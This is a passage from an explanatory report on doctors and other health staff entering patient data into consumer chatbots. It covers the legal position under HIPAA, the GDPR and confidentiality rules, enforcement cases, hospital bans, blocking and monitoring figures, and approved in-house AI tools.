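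Most of the other new state laws concern mental health. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* lists seven laws on AI in clinical care that six states had enacted by mid-2026. Colorado and Maine let therapists use AI for administration and support, but the AI may not communicate with clients as a therapist would or make treatment decisions on its own. In Vermont, mental health professionals may use AI tools that comply with HIPAA if they review the results. The HIPAA condition presumably rules out a personal account without a BAA. Louisiana and Rhode Island require providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit. From January 2027, behavioural health professionals in Arizona must obtain and document informed consent before providing services that involve AI (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*).

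Few of these laws deal with where the patient's data goes. A doctor in Texas could violate HIPAA by pasting a patient's summary into ChatGPT, even if the doctor told her about using it and carefully reviewed the letter it wrote.

### The GDPR and its British version

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, and its main duties remain very similar to those in the EU version. Both versions treat health data as a "special category" that nobody may process unless an exception applies. One exception covers healthcare provided by, or under the responsibility of, a professional bound by secrecy. This exception allows a doctor to write a letter to a patient, but it is much harder to apply to a technology company that may use a summary of the patient's case to improve its models.

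A hospital needs a written contract with any outside company that processes data for it. The contract must require the company to act only on the hospital's instructions, and must cover confidentiality, security, subcontractors, deletion and audits. A doctor's personal account has no such contract. The provider also decides for itself whether to review chats or train on them. When it does either, it is a separate controller rather than the hospital's processor, and the hospital's employee has disclosed a patient's record to it.

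The European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat employees as part of their employer when they handle data for its purposes, and as controllers only when they use it for their own. A doctor writing a discharge letter is doing the hospital's work, so the hospital probably remains the controller and answers for the disclosure, even though it did not approve the chatbot. A doctor who pasted in the same record for a private research project or a book would be more likely to count as a controller.

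The law also restricts sending personal data abroad. The exporter needs either an official decision that the destination protects data adequately or a safeguard such as standard contract clauses. A hospital's lawyers can check this before the hospital buys a product, but a doctor using a chatbot on a phone will not, and may not know which company or country receives the text. Even if the data stayed in Europe, there would still be a breach, because the contract would be missing.

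The hospital must report an unauthorised disclosure to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In the invented case, the deadline is 9 a.m. on Sunday 13 December. The hospital must also tell the woman without undue delay if the risk to her is high. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to the authority to high-risk breaches.

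| | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | A breach, unless the hospital shows a low probability of compromise | A report to the authority, unless risk is unlikely |
| Telling the regulator about one patient | Once a year | Within 72 hours |
| Telling the patient | Within 60 days | Without undue delay, but only if the risk is high |
| Number of patients that changes the duties | 500 | None |

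European regulators should therefore hear about a single pasted summary much sooner than HHS does, but American patients have a stronger right to be told. A European hospital could conclude that the risk was real but not high, report the incident to the authority, and not tell the woman. That conclusion would be hard to justify for a named patient with a sensitive illness. The Dutch data protection authority's 2024 warning, which described the general practice case, advised that an organisation will often have to notify both the authority and the people affected when an employee leaks personal data by using a chatbot against its rules.

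### Medical confidentiality

Doctors' duty of confidentiality long predates data protection law and applies separately from it. In Germany, a doctor who discloses a patient's secrets without authority may be committing a crime. In England, the duty comes mainly from court decisions and professional rules, and unlike the GDPR, it still protects patients after they die.

British doctors usually rely on implied consent when they share information for a patient's direct care. The General Medical Council's confidentiality guidance then requires that patients can find out how doctors use their information, that the doctor has no reason to think the patient objects, and that whoever receives the information understands that it is given in confidence. A medical secretary who types a letter clearly meets the last condition, but a consumer chatbot company does not if its terms allow staff to read chats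 and it does not know that a particular chat concerns a patient.

Individual staff could also commit an offence under section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly disclose personal data without the controller's consent. A clinician has a defence if they reasonably believed that the controller would have agreed. This defence would probably protect a doctor whose hospital had never mentioned chatbots much better than one who had signed a policy forbidding them.

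### The medical device argument

Petersson and colleagues also object that a doctor who asks a general chatbot for a list of possible diagnoses is using it to do the work of a medical device, although it has not gone through the checks required of one. European law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, treatment or certain other medical purposes. The manufacturer must then show that the software is safe and performs as claimed before selling it.

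The argument's weakness is that the definition of a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, as stated in its labels, instructions and advertising. A company that sells a general writing and research assistant, and warns people not to rely on it for diagnosis, has probably not made a medical device. A doctor also doesn't break device law by looking something up in a textbook or a search engine. Most of the duties fall on manufacturers, so a doctor who asks ChatGPT a question is unlikely to be committing an offence under these rules.

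The argument is stronger against companies that promote a product for clinical decisions, and against hospitals that supply a general chatbot to their doctors for that purpose. *Case studies*, from Australia's regulator of health professionals, Ahpra, describes a scribe that drafts a referral letter and adds a plausible diagnosis of its own. Because the scribe suggested a diagnosis, it counts as a medical device, and the supplier needs approval before selling it in Australia unless an exemption applies.

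Even where no medical device rule applies to the doctor, a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis could ask in court why the doctor relied on a tool that nobody had assessed for that use.

### What regulators and professional bodies tell staff

NHS England has been most explicit about voice tools. In 2025 its national chief clinical information officer wrote to doctors about ambient scribes that did not meet NHS standards but were "still being widely used in clinical practice". Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*, which reports the letter via Sky News, quotes its warning that such products threaten clinical safety and risk data protection breaches and "financial exposure". According to the letter, many suppliers approaching NHS organisations had not complied with basic governance standards.

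The letter does not cover chatbots into which doctors paste text, but its reasoning applies to them at least as strongly, since most consumer chatbots make no attempt to meet NHS standards. The letter is also hard for GPs to act on, because they have little time to audit software companies. David Wrigley, deputy chair of the British Medical Association's GP committee, responded that GPs need help from people who can check whether products are safe and secure, and that NHS England should provide it.

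In another Ahpra case study, reviewed in August 2024, a practitioner dictates clinical findings to ChatGPT, asks for a grammatically correct version and pastes the result into the notes. Ahpra does not explicitly prohibit this, but it expects the practitioner to have explained the use of AI and obtained informed consent beforehand, and to know where the data will be stored and for how long. It warns that storing the data outside Australia could lead to unintentional breaches of Australian privacy law.

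Ahpra also states that information given to public AI tools often "becomes owned by the software". That is too strong for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's terms let users keep ownership of what they type. The practical concern is still sound, because a company can read, keep or train on text it doesn't own.

According to the Dutch authority, chatbot use that breaks an employer's rules can be a data breach that the employer has to report. Use that the employer allows is not a breach in that sense, but the authority warns that it is often still unlawful. Permitting the practice is therefore not enough to make it legal, and the employer also needs a proper arrangement with the provider.

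Ontario's health privacy law makes a hospital responsible for patient information that its doctors and other staff handle, and staff may use or disclose it only as the hospital permits. The province's privacy commissioner therefore addressed its recommendations in the Otter case to the hospital. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in legal cases, advises them to obtain patients' consent before using an AI scribe. Health New Zealand bans entering confidential patient information into tools it has not approved.

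| Country and source | Is patient data ever allowed? | Is the patient's consent needed? | Who answers for a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (HHS) | Yes, with a BAA | Not for ordinary treatment | The hospital or practice, and any company acting as its business associate |
| United Kingdom (NHS England, data protection law) | Yes, in tools that meet the required standards | Implied consent is usually enough for direct care | Mainly the organisation, though staff can commit an offence |
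| Netherlands (data protection authority) | Only if the employer permits it and the arrangement is lawful | The employer's rules and a legal basis matter more | The employer |
| Australia (Ahpra) | Yes, if the practitioner has dealt with consent and storage | Yes, and it must be informed | The practitioner, in Ahpra's guidance |
| Ontario (health privacy statute) | Yes, if the hospital permits it | Professional advice is to obtain it for scribes | The hospital |
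| New Zealand (Health New Zealand) | Not in unapproved tools | Consent does not lift the ban | Staff are responsible for their other uses of generative AI |

None of these bodies completely bans the use of patient data in AI tools. They disagree most about consent. Some of their apparent disagreement about responsibility arises because they regulate different parties. Ahpra regulates individual practitioners, while HHS and the data protection authorities deal mainly with organisations. An Australian doctor's hospital may also have to answer for a breach, and an American doctor may also have to answer to a licensing board.

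### Consent, and what patients know

Asking the woman before pasting in her summary would be more respectful, but it would not necessarily make the disclosure lawful. In the United States, she could in principle sign a written authorisation that names the chatbot company as the recipient and states the purpose, but nobody is likely to draw one up at the end of a long shift. Under the GDPR, her consent would have to be explicit and freely given, and it is doubtful that she could consent freely from a hospital bed when the person asking is her doctor. She would also need to know what the company might do with the text, which many doctors couldn't tell her.

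Few patients know enough about the use of AI in their care to object to it unless they are asked. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Only 16% said that, to the best of their knowledge, a healthcare provider had used AI in their care. Another 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. Among those who said yes, only 22% felt they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it.

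Ashoo compares Pew's results with the American Medical Association's survey, in which 72% of physicians used at least one kind of AI, but acknowledges that the two surveys measured different things. Part of the gap is expected, because a physician who uses AI for one task counts as a user even though it may never affect most of that physician's patients. Pew also asked about AI of every kind, so its survey didn't measure how many patients are unaware that someone has pasted their records into a chatbot. The 46% who were unsure are probably the most informative group, because their uncertainty suggests that patients often have no way of finding out.

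In the Pew survey, 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. 80% wanted to know if AI was used to explain laboratory results, the closest of Pew's examples to the woman's letter, and more than half wanted to know even when AI schedules an appointment. 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

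American law gives patients little control over whether their information is processed with AI. A patient can ask a hospital not to do this, but as Holland & Hart note, the hospital generally doesn't have to agree. The new state laws mostly give patients a right to be told about AI use, which in practice allows them to object or go elsewhere. That right helps very little if the hospital doesn't know that the doctor used a chatbot.

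### Penalties so far

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published a fine against a healthcare organisation, or a disciplinary finding against a clinician, for putting patient data into a chatbot. The closest action over a chatbot itself came from outside healthcare. After the child protection case in Victoria, the state's information commissioner issued the department responsible a compliance notice, which is a binding order to change practice.

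The lack of penalties does not mean that regulators tolerate the practice, since the largest American cases became public only in the second half of 2026 and investigations take years. Two older cases, in which staff put patient data into ordinary consumer or cloud services, give a better idea of what regulators might do.

In the American case, trainee doctors in three departments of Oregon Health & Science University stored patient information in a Google cloud service, though the university had no contract with Google for this, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oregon Health & Science University to pay $2.7M*. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with the university records that this lasted from January 2011 to July 2013 and affected 3,044 patients. HHS treated the lack of a business associate agreement (BAA) as a violation in itself. The agreement does not mention any misuse of the data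 by Google or anyone else.

The university paid $2.7 million in 2016, three years after it reported the problem, without admitting liability. The settlement also covered a stolen laptop, a lack of encryption and other security failings, so the sum was not for the use of an unapproved cloud service alone. The university also had to accept three years of supervision, train staff on internet storage and on when they need a BAA, and report to HHS any employee who broke its privacy rules.

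In the British case, 26 staff at NHS Lanarkshire, a Scottish health board, had access to a WhatsApp group where they entered patient data more than 500 times between April 2020 and April 2022. The data included names, addresses, clinical images and screenshots. The board had made WhatsApp available early in the pandemic for basic communication, but had not approved it for patient data and did not know staff were using it that way. Someone who did not work for the board was added to the group by mistake. The board reported itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, which in 2023 issued a reprimand, a public finding of fault without a fine.

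The ICO reprimanded the health board, not the 26 staff. It found that the board had made the app available without suitable policies, clear guidance or an assessment of the risks of sharing patient data through it. Its commissioner, John Edwards, acknowledged the pressure of the pandemic but said there was "no excuse for letting data protection standards slip". A hospital without a chatbot policy in 2026 would have even less excuse, since the risk is now well known.

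A chatbot case could be better or worse for a hospital than a WhatsApp case. It could be worse because a chatbot company has to process the readable text to answer it, whereas WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them. It could be better because a WhatsApp group spreads data among many people, while a chatbot prompt may never be seen by anyone. Lanarkshire had also made the app available to its staff, and a hospital that never supplied ChatGPT could say it had not done the same.

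A written policy is not necessarily enough. In the Oregon case, HHS acknowledged that the university had adopted policies under the HIPAA rules, but found that it had failed to prevent, detect and correct security violations. A hospital that forbids unapproved chatbots but never checks whether staff comply could face the same criticism.

HHS might also penalise a hospital for leaving chatbots out of its risk analysis, without ruling on chatbots themselves. Physicians Practice's *HHS OCR’s continued enforcement under its Risk Analysis Initiative* (2026) reports that in March 2026 HHS's civil rights office, which enforces HIPAA, announced its twelfth settlement in a campaign against organisations that have not properly analysed the risks to their electronic PHI. Holland & Hart put civil penalties at up to $50,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, with annual limits of $25,000 to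 about $2 million depending on how blameworthy the organisation was. In the EU, the maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although countries may exempt public bodies.

An employed doctor faces a more immediate prospect of discipline from the hospital than from a regulator. HHS requires hospitals to have and apply sanctions against staff who break breach notification policies. But a doctor who expects punishment has a reason to delete the chat and keep quiet, and under both American and European rules, the hospital's deadline for reporting a breach normally starts only when someone other than that doctor finds out.

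## Whether bans, blocking and monitoring reduce the use

Hospitals can block much of the chatbot traffic on their own computers, but nobody has shown that this reduces how much patient data clinicians enter into consumer accounts overall. The main gap is that clinicians can still use chatbots on their personal phones. The published evidence is mostly reports of bans without follow-up, figures from a company that sells monitoring software, and the opinions of doctors and managers.

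### How the four measures work

A written ban is a rule in a policy, staff email or employment contract. It applies on every device, including a doctor's own phone, but it doesn't help the hospital find out who is breaking it.

A website block stops hospital computers, or anything on the hospital's network, from connecting to listed addresses. The hospital can also log attempts to open them. A block is awkward for a hospital that pays for enterprise accounts with a chatbot, because staff may reach both those and their consumer accounts through the same site.

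Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects content leaving a device or network. A program on the computer reads the text before the browser encrypts it, or the hospital's network decrypts the traffic, reads it and encrypts it again. The software checks the text against rules, such as the format of the hospital's record numbers or a list of patients' names. If something matches, the software can record the event, alert the security team or stop the upload.

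Like redaction tools, DLP finds identifiers much more easily than descriptions that could identify a patient. The discharge summary in the invented case would probably trigger several rules if the doctor pasted it whole, but a question about a 54-year-old woman with an uncommon disease might trigger none. Stricter rules would catch more such questions but also interrupt more harmless work.

An upload warning relies on the same detection but leaves the decision to the user. In *Sensitive Health Data at Risk From AI Tools, Report Warns*, Turner gives the example of a worker who tries to upload a file containing patients' names to ChatGPT and gets a message asking whether to proceed. This kind of warning could help the residents who thought only names were confidential, by correcting the mistake just before they act on it.

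| Measure | What the hospital learns | Effect on a personal phone with a mobile connection |
|---|---|---|
| Written prohibition | Only what people report | The rule applies, but the hospital can't see whether the doctor follows it |
| Website block | Attempts to open listed sites | None |
| DLP software | Content that matches a rule | None |
| Upload warning | Matches, and whether the user went ahead | None |

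A hospital can install monitoring software on the phones it owns, and on personal phones if their owners agree. It can monitor other phones only while they use its network, and then it can usually see which site a doctor visits but not what the doctor types.

Upload warnings have the most direct evidence of an immediate effect. Turner cites a report in which 73% of employees across all industries did not proceed with an upload after a warning. That figure would include an employee who deleted the names and tried again, and might include one who switched to a phone, so it does not measure how many abandoned the task. It also has no comparison group, and healthcare staff under time pressure may behave differently.

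### The Perth order

Perth's South Metropolitan Health Service issued one of the earliest bans in healthcare. On 8 May 2023, its chief executive, Paul Forden, emailed all staff, ordering them to immediately stop using AI for work that included "any patient or potentially sensitive health service information". The Medical Republic's *Ban on bot use when patient data involved* quotes the email, which was titled "Restrictions on the use of ChatGPT". Forden's reasons were that ChatGPT offered no assurance of patient confidentiality and that the service did not fully understand the security risks.

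The service did not ban AI altogether, and was testing an AI dictation tool for medical records at the time. Forden described the email as a precaution prompted by one doctor's use of a chatbot for a discharge summary. The service does not seem to have counted how many other staff used ChatGPT, so nobody could work out whether the order reduced that number.

The rules in Western Australia have since become more detailed. By February 2025, clinicians could use Microsoft's Copilot with enterprise data protection through their health service login, according to the Office of the Chief Psychiatrist's *AI in Mental Health* (2025). In September 2025, the state introduced a mandatory policy that also binds South Metropolitan. WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) explicitly covers work-related use on private devices, and its *Artificial Intelligence Standard* (2025) limits staff to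 AI systems the health service has assessed and approved.

The state requires each health service to report once a year on its own compliance and breaches, and it can also carry out audits. A health service can only report the breaches it knows about, so a doctor's use of ChatGPT on a personal phone would rarely appear in these reports. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the 2023 order or the 2025 policy.

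### Later bans

Other Australian states chose different limits. South Australia's SA Health banned all staff from using generative AI in November 2024 while it evaluated the risks, according to AusDoc's *State health department bans doctors from using generative AI such as ChatGPT*. NSW Health (2024) told staff in New South Wales not to use tools such as ChatGPT for any clinical purpose, but allowed some other uses, such as a manager asking for team event ideas.

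New Zealand's experience suggests that a written ban does not end the practice. In September 2023, the national health service told staff not to enter patient data into generative AI tools or use them for documentation about individual patients. McBeth (2023), in *Te Whatu Ora advises against using Generative AI in health*, reports that the guidance came with posters and a screensaver. By 2026, a senior manager in the Rotorua Lakes district was threatening mental health and addiction staff with disciplinary action if they wrote clinical notes with free tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The manager presumably believed that some staff were doing so, though the 2023 rule may still have reduced the number who did.

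In March 2026 Israel's Health Ministry told all health organisations in writing to stop using public AI tools on their networks. In June it blocked the tools on government hospital computers, as Hadar (2026) reports in *Israel blocks public AI tools on government hospital computers*. The ministry was worried about cyberattacks and leaks of patient information. Its head of information security had warned that hostile actors were exploiting AI tools in attacks on health organisations.

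Within days of Israel's block on AI tools in hospitals, doctors told reporters that it would only move the use elsewhere. Shahar Shelly, who directs the neurology department at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, accepted that the block would stop attackers from entering the hospital network through these tools. But he said its effect on doctors who wanted to consult a chatbot would be "close to zero", because they could upload the patient's information from a phone. Another physician, unnamed in *Israel blocks hospital AI tools* (Hadar, 2026), used chatbots on a laptop brought from home because hospitals block so many websites.

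These interviews show that doctors can easily avoid the block, but not how many do so with patient data. The unnamed physician seems to have carried the laptop before the June block, and mentioned using AI for presentations and grant applications, not for diagnosing patients. Petersson and colleagues had also described Swedish physicians using ChatGPT on private devices, which a hospital block would not have reached.

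A block can also remove uses that need no patient data. Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, restricted access to OpenEvidence after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. OpenEvidence is a medical reference tool, not a general chatbot, and ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that about 952,000 US clinicians queried it between January 2024 and June 2026. The restriction cut off doctors who had asked the tool only about published research, and Monument's chief information officer faced objections.

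Unlike these healthcare bans, the Victorian child protection case has a count from before the ban. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the department's workforce, had visited ChatGPT's website, according to techpartner.news' *VIC case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. The state's information commissioner then ordered the department to forbid generative AI and block it on internal systems. Counting visits again after the block would not measure its full effect, because a working block would cut visits on the department's network almost to zero even if all of those employees had switched to their phones.

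### What Netskope's figures measure

Netskope publishes the most detailed figures on how healthcare staff use AI, as opposed to what they say in surveys. It sells software that monitors and controls traffic to websites and cloud services, and its reports use anonymised data from a subset of its healthcare customers who gave permission. *GenAI drives patient data policy breaches in healthcare* (Tarre, 2026) describes the 2026 sample as worldwide. These organisations had all bought security software, so they may control AI use more tightly than the average hospital. The data covers other staff as well as clinicians.

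A violation is any activity that breaks a data rule in the organisation's security software. Netskope's healthcare reports give no standard rule, so one hospital might record a violation for any patient's name and another only for a file with many record numbers. Turner describes staff who "attempt" to upload data, which suggests that the totals include uploads the software blocked. "Regulated data" includes health records, but can also include other personal or financial information protected by laws or regulations.

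The table combines Netskope's 2025 healthcare report, Turner's additional figures from it, and the later report by Netskope (2026).

| Measure | March 2024 to March 2025 | December 2024 to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated data, as a share of all cloud violations | 81% | Not reported |
| Regulated data, as a share of generative AI violations | 44% | 89% |
| Users with personal AI accounts | Fell from 87% to 71% | Personal only: fell from 82% to 32% |
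| Users with employer-managed accounts only | Not reported | Rose from 12% to 56% |
| Users who switched between the two | Not reported | Rose from 5% to 10% |
| Organisations using DLP to control generative AI | Rose from 31% to 54% | Not reported |

The share of generative AI violations that involved regulated data roughly doubled, from 44% to 89%. The 81% figure is not comparable because it covers violations across all cloud services, including personal file storage.

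This doubling could have happened without staff uploading more patient data. In the earlier period, 44 of every 100 AI violations involved regulated data and 56 involved other material, mainly source code and intellectual property. If programmers moved to approved tools and the 56 fell to about 5, regulated data would make up 89% of the total even though its count stayed at 44. The organisations in the sample, and their rules, may also have changed.

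A share of violations doesn't show the rate of use, because it leaves out how many violations there were and how many people could have caused them. A hospital where 89 of 100 violations involve regulated data has a higher share than one where 500 of 1,000 do, but far fewer disclosures. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* gives a count from another Netskope report, an average of 223 incidents per organisation per month across all industries. That count isn't a rate per employee, and it would rise if organisations simply switched on more detection rules.

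The account figures are more informative about shadow AI. The share of users with a personal account, including those who switched between account types, fell from about 87% to 42% during 2025. The number of these users would have stayed the same if the total number of AI users had roughly doubled. That may well have happened. Netskope reports strong growth in AI use but doesn't publish the number of users.

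The figures also leave out use on personal phones. Suppose an organisation had 82 people who used only personal accounts, 12 who used only managed accounts and 5 who used both. If 75 of the 82 moved to their phones and nobody else changed, Netskope would see personal-only use fall to 29% and managed-only use rise to 50%, which is close to the change it reported. That is unlikely, because the number of visible users would have fallen by three-quarters while Netskope was reporting growth. But it is quite plausible that some people switched to managed accounts and others moved to their phones.

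News reports have sometimes overstated these figures. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Workers Violating Patient Privacy by Uploading Sensitive Data* gives the 71% as a share of healthcare workers, but it is a share of only those who used generative AI. Turner writes that more than two in three users send sensitive data to personal accounts, but having a personal account does not show what someone typed into it.

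The figures also do not show whether blocking caused the fall in personal accounts. In the 2026 report, the apps that healthcare organisations most often banned were ZeroGPT (63% of organisations) and Particular Audience (52%), an AI platform originally built for retail search. ChatGPT was still in use at 68% of organisations. Netskope itself attributes the fall to organisations moving users to managed tools. It also sells the blocking and data loss prevention software it recommends, so it would benefit if hospitals thought both that the danger was large and that such controls worked.

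### Tools and agents that IT has not found

Blocking and monitoring get harder when staff build their own tools. In a survey of 151 healthcare leaders by Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare organisations, 70% had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security. The survey concerned scripts and other small programs that staff write with AI coding assistants. Nearly nine in ten of the leaders also said that security or compliance staff always or usually reviewed AI-written code that touched patient data. Pogorelec points out that a review covers only the code that someone submits, so the two findings can both be true.

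In the same survey, 93% of leaders said that real patient information reached coding assistants at least some of the time. The data can therefore go to an outside company before the tool being built is finished. Training had not prevented this, since 93% had also trained at least some staff in safe use. Paubox recommends requiring artificial patient data for testing and enforcing that rule in the coding tools.

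Software often reaches a chatbot's model without using the chatbot's website. Netskope found that 63% of healthcare organisations had connections to the separate address that software uses to reach OpenAI's models. A hospital that blocks only the ChatGPT site could therefore still have a script sending patient data to OpenAI. Many connections to that address are presumably approved, so blocking it too could disable software the hospital relies on.

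An unapproved agent is harder to control because, once someone has given it access, it can act on its own and collect information that nobody selected. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Health care's emerging risk* that 28% of the 250 security and AI officials in the Imprivata survey said their organisation routinely used agents, and another 44% said theirs was testing them. These figures include approved agents, and the survey's finding on deployment without formal IT approval combined tools and agents, so neither shows how common unapproved agents are.

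Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests giving an agent access only for a specific task and a limited time. This could limit the damage an agent does, by mistake or otherwise, but only if the hospital knows the agent exists. If an agent works through a doctor's login, its activity may look much like the doctor's. Imprivata sells software for managing logins and access, so it has a commercial interest in this solution too.

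### The case for a ban and the case against it

The best argument for a ban is that prevention works better than trying to retrieve the data. A hospital cannot check whether a chatbot company has deleted every copy of a summary, and the Washington psychiatric facilities in 葉's report had to rely on the staff involved to delete their own uploads. A clear rule also removes doubt about what staff may do, and makes it harder for them to say they thought the hospital would have agreed. Pasting identifiable patient data into a consumer account is usually unlawful anyway, so banning it prevents no legitimate use.

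Technical controls may also prevent the largest disclosures, even if they miss the most common ones. A clinician can easily retype a short question on a phone, but moving a spreadsheet of 3,000 patients there is much harder. DLP software on a hospital computer would have a reasonable chance of recognising such a file, because it contains thousands of record numbers in the same format. A block also adds a little effort, which may stop someone who is only mildly tempted.

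Opponents argue that bans hide the practice. New Zealand's Public Service Association, the union that represents many health workers, objected to the Rotorua memo because it would make staff afraid to ask questions or seek help. The union's *Threats Won’t Fix Health NZ’s AI Problem, Investment Will* argues that threats will "drive the practice underground". The union represents the staff whom managers threatened, but its concern is reasonable. The Hawaii hospital learned about its disclosure because two employees reported it, and staff who expect punishment would be less likely to report one.

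When clinicians switch to using chatbots on their phones, disclosures can become more serious and harder to find. A doctor who photographs a screen may leave extra copies of the record, and the hospital loses the logs that might have shown which patients to notify.

The two sides are partly arguing about different measures. The risk that staff will report less comes mainly from punishment, and their move to phones comes mainly from blocking, whereas legal clarity requires only a written rule. The union itself accepts that AI use needs careful regulation. A hospital could forbid patient data in consumer accounts, allow questions about the literature, and promise not to discipline staff who promptly report an honest mistake. Nobody appears to have tested whether this combination works better than a blanket ban.

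### Studies that could show an effect

The simplest convincing study would be a randomised trial. A hospital group could switch on upload warnings in a random half of its departments and compare the two halves a few months later. It would need to count uploads on its network and also survey staff anonymously about chatbot use on phones and personal accounts, because staff who switched to their phones would otherwise be counted as having stopped.

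If randomisation is impractical, researchers could compare hospitals that introduce a ban with similar hospitals that don't, both before and after:

effect = (change in hospitals with a ban) − (change in hospitals without one)

Chatbot use is growing quickly, so hospitals with a ban need to be compared with hospitals without one. Suppose the share of staff entering patient data rose from 15% to 20% in hospitals with a ban and from 15% to 30% in hospitals without one. The ban may have kept the share 10 percentage points lower than it would have been, even though the share still rose. This estimate would be misleading if hospitals tended to introduce bans just when use among their own staff was rising unusually fast.

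Staff may not answer truthfully about something that could get them fired, so researchers could use a list experiment. They give half the staff a list of four harmless activities and ask only how many they have done. The other half get the same list plus "pasted patient information into a personal chatbot account". If the averages are 1.80 and 1.95, the difference suggests that about 15% have done it, without any individual having to admit it. But with 1,000 people in each half and a typical spread of about one activity, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, which is too large to detect a small effect of a ban.

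The existing surveys can't establish whether bans reduce use. In the 2025 survey by Blease and colleagues, 91% of GPs said their employer had not prohibited generative AI, and only 35 of 1,005 reported a ban. To reliably detect a drop in use from 25% without a ban to 15% with one, researchers would need about 250 GPs in each group. If bans are as rare as in that survey, they would have to survey about 7,000 GPs to find 250 who were subject to one. Even then, the survey couldn't show whether the ban or the behaviour came first.

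*Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* surveyed 1,136 US nurses and found links between their use of generative AI and conditions at work, including training and support. It surveyed each nurse only once, so it cannot show whether those conditions changed nurses' use. The nurses were recruited from a commercial panel, and the survey measured any work-related use, which could include tools that employers had approved.

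No published study of healthcare staff appears to have tested any of the four measures with a randomised trial, a before-and-after comparison with other hospitals, or a list experiment. Upload warnings would probably be the easiest to test, since a hospital that already has DLP software could turn them on in one department at a time, in random order.

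## Whether approved alternatives reduce the use

Many hospitals supply their own AI tools in the hope that staff will stop using consumer accounts. Providence, a 52-hospital system based in Washington State, built a private chatbot for its 120,000 staff partly for this reason, according to *Why Providence created its own ChatGPT* in Becker's Hospital Review. Its chief information officer, B.J. Moore, expected people to use generative AI regardless, and Providence did not want a ban to push them onto personal computers. The reasoning is plausible, but no published account of a healthcare deployment appears to compare staff's use of consumer chatbots before and after the approved tool arrived.

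### How each kind of tool changes the data path

| Approved tool | Where the patient's data goes | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise chatbot under a BAA | To the chatbot company, under contract | Copy text from the record |
| Hospital-run interface to a commercial model | Through the hospital's software to a model in a contracted cloud | Copy text from the record |
| Model on the hospital's own machines | Nowhere outside the hospital | Copy text from the record |
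| Assistant inside the medical record | From the record to a model the hospital has approved | Type a request |
| Approved ambient scribe | A recording of the consultation goes to the scribe company, under contract | Start the recording and check the note |

InternalGPT is a chatbot interface run by Boston Children's Hospital. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a prompt passes through the hospital's software, on servers it rents from Amazon, to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft has signed a BAA and does not keep the conversation, but the hospital keeps an encrypted log. The text still leaves the hospital, as it would from a consumer account, but the hospital controls the lasting copy and can look up what a doctor entered.

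In March 2025, the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, opened a platform that runs Meta's Llama 3.2 model on the hospital's own on-site server, according to *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026). No chatbot company receives the prompts, but the hospital has to maintain the server and can only use models whose developers let others download them.

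Clinicians don't need to copy anything to use an assistant inside the medical record. At Duke Health in North Carolina, they type a request in a patient's chart, and a tool called Scout searches that patient's record and answers with citations. According to Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform*, Stanford's equivalent, ChatEHR, lets users narrow the dates and types of data before they start, which also limits what the model receives. These assistants can also keep data from the model's developer. When UW Health in Wisconsin tested GPT-4 inside Epic in 2023, OpenAI neither received nor stored patient information, according to *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*.

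An ambient scribe may capture more than a pasted note, because it records whatever the patient and any relatives say. It can replace a chatbot for writing up a visit, but not for translating a leaflet or looking up a rare disease. A health system may therefore need several approved tools to cover what staff do with one consumer chatbot. In Scientific American's *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening*, a clinician describes using a record summariser and experimenting with ChatEHR in addition to a scribe.

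### Medical chatbots that clinicians choose themselves

Some clinicians have moved from general chatbots to medical ones without their employer's help. One medical chatbot, OpenEvidence, is free to verified health professionals in the United States. It searches a library that includes leading medical journals and bases its answers on what it finds.

*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at a large teaching hospital that had not endorsed any AI tool. Of the 54 who answered in August and September 2025, 28 reported using OpenEvidence and four reported using ChatGPT. The form allowed only one answer, so anyone who used both had to leave one out. Four is therefore a minimum for ChatGPT, and the survey cannot show that OpenEvidence had replaced it.

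The most common use of AI, by 32 of the 36 users, was to answer miscellaneous clinical questions, such as those about rare drug side effects, which need no patient data. But 31 used it to list possible diagnoses, and OpenEvidence can also write patient handouts and letters to insurers. These tasks give users a reason to enter details from the record, as the physician at Monument Health did with more than 100 patients. Better medical sources make a tool's answers more trustworthy, but they don't affect whether disclosing those details is lawful.

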